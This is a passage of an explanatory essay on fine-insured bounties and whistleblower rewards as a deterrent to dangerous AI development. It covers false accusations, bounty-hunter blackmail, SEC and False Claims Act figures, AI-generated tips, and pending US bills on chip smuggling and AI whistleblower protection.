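Robin Hanson's original proposal adds a further safeguard by making hunters fully responsible for any harm they do in pursuing a suspect. If that includes an acquitted lab's defence costs, as in Becker and Stigler's scheme, a hunter needs an 18% chance of success to make the $10 million bounty worth pursuing, but a 2.2% chance is still enough for a $100 million bounty.

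Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, calculate how large a sanction must be to deter false accusations. In their model, an employee who accuses a firm receives a reward if the court convicts the firm and pays a sanction if the court acquits it. The sanction, which works like the penalty P in the earlier formula, must be at least the reward multiplied by the odds of a wrongful conviction. If the chance of wrongful conviction is 5% (odds of 1 to 19), a $10 million reward requires a sanction of at least about $526,000. A $100 million reward requires about $5.3 million, more than most people own, which is why Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that large rewards require criminal penalties. Proving that an accuser lied is also harder than winning an acquittal. If courts punished only one in five of the false accusers who lost,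 the sanction would have to be five times as large.

False accusations also weaken the deterrent. Suppose the fine is $50 million, and courts convict 70% of accused labs that are guilty and 20% of those that are innocent. If hunters accuse every guilty lab and no innocent ones, breaking the law raises a lab's expected fine from zero to $35 million. If they accuse every lab, breaking the law raises it from $10 million to $35 million, an increase of only $25 million.

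A stricter standard of proof would protect innocent labs but let more guilty ones go free. Robin Hanson instead suggests that courts could do without juries and accept weaker proof, if people trust competing bounty hunters more than they trust police and prosecutors. But if the chance of convicting an innocent lab rose from 1% to 5%, the expected reward for a false accusation would rise from $100,000 to $500,000. In Buccirossi and colleagues' model, only more accurate courts reduce both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals.

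A small reward may not cover what an insider loses by speaking out, which can be a great deal. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. An insider who expected to lose $2 million and had a 70% chance of winning a case would need a reward of at least $2.9 million to break even on average. But a reward that large could attract many weak accusations from outsiders, who have no job or shares to lose.

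### Deals in place of reports

A bounty hunter with good evidence may earn more by keeping quiet. In an example from Extinction Bounties, the lab offers the hunter $15 million for silence. If the hunter accepts, they make $5 million more than the official bounty, the lab saves $35 million, and the dangerous work continues.

Overcoming Bias' *Bounty Hunter Blackmail* lists some obstacles to deals in which a lab pays a bounty hunter to stay silent. Another hunter may find the same evidence, and the blackmailer may be bluffing or recording the conversation to prove the lab's guilt. The blackmailer can also demand more money later, so the lab would want to spread its payments over time. Robin Hanson still thinks the law would have to ban these deals and most contact between hunters and insurers when the fine is more than about three times the bounty. One drawback of the ban is that a hunter who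 saw a crime coming could no longer warn the insurer.

Giving the whole fine to the bounty hunter, as in the Arkansas example, leaves the hunter and the offender much less to bargain over. But the larger reward also encourages weak accusations, and an offender can get the money back by arranging for a friend to report the offence first.

Innocent labs might pay for silence too. A lab with a 5% chance of wrongful conviction faces an expected fine of $2.5 million and a defence bill of $2 million, so it should be willing to pay up to $4.5 million to avoid a trial. The hunter expects to make only $300,000 by going to court. Any settlement between those two amounts leaves both sides better off, and no judge examines the accusation. Paying hunters only after a conviction therefore won't deter false accusations unless private settlements are rare.

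Insurers might also keep evidence to themselves. Extinction Bounties' *The Forward* tells a story in which an insurer learns that an agricultural company is cutting corners on safety, and demands a quarter of a new employee's pay as a premium. Insurers' demands make hiring so hard that the company goes bankrupt. Staff from the insurer are then rumoured to have sold the evidence back to the founder. The insurers stopped a dangerous project, but nobody prosecuted the company or warned its neighbours.

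### Waiting and staged violations

A hunter who learns that a lab is about to break the law earns nothing by preventing it, and may wait until the offence is complete. Repeated fines make waiting more attractive. Suppose a claim against one researcher grows by $1 million a day, and each day a rival has a 5% chance of claiming it first. The hunter does best to wait until the claim is worth about $19 million. More rivals would shorten the delay, but even 19 days may be too long if the violation could cause a catastrophe.

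Landes and Posner listed luring someone into an offence among the abuses by private enforcers. Robin Hanson warns that a large gap between the fine and the bounty can lead bounty hunters to create crimes if the bounty is higher, and governments to do so if the fine is higher. *Fine-insured bounties as AI deterrent* presents one form of this as an advantage, suggesting that a high bounty could lead people to bring AI researchers into a state with a bounty law to collect the reward.

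Compulsory insurance would also let a researcher profit from fraud by starting a banned training run, having a friend report it and sharing the $10 million bounty while the insurer paid the fine. Insurers would watch their clients closely, and could make them pay part of each fine or accept a prison sentence on conviction, both of which Robin Hanson would allow. These measures would work better against researchers with careers to protect than against someone planning a single fraud.

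### Lawful work near the line

*Extinction Bounties* says the most serious objection may be that researchers would avoid lawful work, including work on AI safety, for fear of breaking a vague rule. A researcher with a 1% chance of wrongly incurring a $50 million fine would cost an insurer $500,000 on average, and few research projects could afford a premium that high. Insurers would also have to charge more to people who seem likely to break the rule. *Fine-insured bounties as AI deterrent* suggests that someone with a history of buying AI chips would pay more, as a driver who runs red lights does, even though buying chips is legal.

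The essay counts the fear as a benefit because it aims to stop AI progress altogether. Extinction Bounties considers the scheme too strong for everyday offences, where some leniency is desirable, and would reserve it for a short list of practices that could cause extinction. This would protect most people, but the list would have to distinguish a dangerous experiment from a safety test that uses the same methods. A limit on the computing power of a training run would be clearer than a ban on "advancing AI", though it would miss dangerous work below the limit.

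### What American whistleblowers earn

No country has adopted fine-insured bounties, but the United States already pays people who report fraud. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects if their information leads to penalties above $1 million. SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives these figures:

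| Fiscal year 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Tips received | about 27,000 |
| Tips from just two people | about 12,000 |
| People who received awards | 48 |
| Total awarded | over $60 million |
| People denied an award | 275 |
| People barred for frivolous award claims | 5 |

Excluding tips from the two most prolific senders, the SEC made about one award for every 310 tips. This ratio doesn't show how many tips were false, because cases take years, so most of the awards concerned earlier tips, and a correct tip may lead to no case or to a penalty below $1 million. The 275 denials don't measure false accusations either. They went to people who asked for a share of a penalty the SEC had already won, often when their information had played no part in the case.

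The total was far below the $255 million that the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) records for the previous year. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) suggests that one reason is closer scrutiny of claims. A single award of about $98 million also inflated the earlier total.

The SEC can drop a weak tip before the accused company has to defend itself, whereas a bounty hunter could go straight to court. A closer precedent for bounties is the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. The Justice Department counted a record 1,297 such suits in fiscal 2025, up from 980 the year before, according to JD Supra's *DOJ’s 2025 False Claims Act Report Cites $6.8 Billion in Recoveries*. These and earlier whistleblower suits brought more than $5.3 billion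 in settlements and judgments in 2025. The government may not collect all of the year's total, because it includes large judgments still on appeal, one for $1.6 billion, according to the Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*.

There is good evidence that rewards help expose more real violations. Buccirossi and colleagues cite a study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales of reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in industries where False Claims Act rewards were available, such as health care, and 14% elsewhere. The industries may differ in other ways, and the study leaves out accusations against innocent companies because it starts from reported frauds.

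The evidence on false reports is thinner. FREE Policy Briefs mentions only a few anecdotal cases of malicious or false reporting in the United States, and points to an overview by Nyreröd and Spagnolo. Spagnolo is also one of the economists behind the model above, who favour rewards if the sanctions are right. The small number of known cases is somewhat reassuring after decades of large rewards, but it mostly concerns deliberate lies, which are a crime in sworn statements. The legal scholar Amanda Rose, whom Buccirossi and colleagues quote, expects few fabrications but worries that a large reward could lead people to see honest conduct as suspicious. Someone who sincerely makes that mistake has not committed perjury.

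The SEC also uses its awards to discourage delay and complicity. In fiscal 2025 it reduced eight awards because the whistleblower had waited unreasonably long, and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. A fine-insured bounty could copy both rules, but delay would be hard to prove without knowing when the hunter found the evidence.

### Tips written by AI

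A tip to the SEC can qualify with original analysis of public data, without inside information, and AI can produce such analysis cheaply. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders predict a flood of tips in *AI and the SEC Whistleblower Program* (Schneier on Security, October 2024), because people lose nothing by sending frivolous tips, which take up the SEC's time.

The average award in fiscal 2025 was about $1.25 million. A tip that takes $5,000 worth of work is worth sending if it has at least a 0.4% chance of an average award. If AI reduces the cost to $5, a chance of one in 250,000 is enough. The same arithmetic applied to curl's bounty, but here the reward is much larger and a false report accuses a company of a crime or a civil offence.

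Schneier and Sanders also expect companies to use tips against each other. A company could flood the SEC with minor but accurate reports about its rivals so that staff never get to its own offences. Ransomware gangs have already threatened to report victims to the SEC if the victims don't pay, and Schneier and Sanders ask whether whistleblowing firms might offer to drop an investigation for a "kill fee". This would be the same blackmail problem, in a scheme that caps the official reward at 30% of the penalty.

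The flood of tips had not clearly arrived by 2025. Excluding the two prolific senders, the SEC received about 11,000 tips in each of 2023 and 2024, according to Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*, and about 15,000 in 2025. AI may explain some of the increase, but the SEC does not track how many tips are AI-written. The agency can also use AI to sort the tips it receives.

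### Bills in Congress

In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner. The bill would pay people for reporting illegal exports, including the smuggling of advanced AI chips. Whistleblowers would receive 10% to 30% of the fines the government collects (Congressional Record, 2026). To qualify, they would have to submit their information under penalty of perjury.

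The Commerce Department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible, and could ban people who repeatedly sent non-credible ones. A banned person might evade the ban by reporting anonymously, which the bill allows, but would probably have to give a name to collect any money. The 60-day deadline could be hard to meet if AI multiplied the number of reports.

The bill generally denies awards to a company's own compliance staff and internal auditors. They can qualify if they reported the problem inside the company at least 120 days earlier, if the company is obstructing an investigation, or if reporting is necessary to prevent serious financial harm. These rules reduce the temptation for auditors to save up findings for a reward, but still let them receive one if the company does nothing.

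The main bill for people who report dangerous AI development, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect employees from retaliation. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* notes that the bill does not directly offer awards. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. An AI employee can already earn an SEC award, but only by reporting a violation of securities law, such as misleading investors about a model.

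Grassley's bill would protect warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger to the public even if the company has broken no law. Sayidali and colleagues consider this its most important feature, because many of the worst risks from advanced AI are not yet illegal. A share of a fine cannot reward such a warning, because there is no fine without an offence. Congress would have to outlaw the dangerous conduct first or fund the reward another way.
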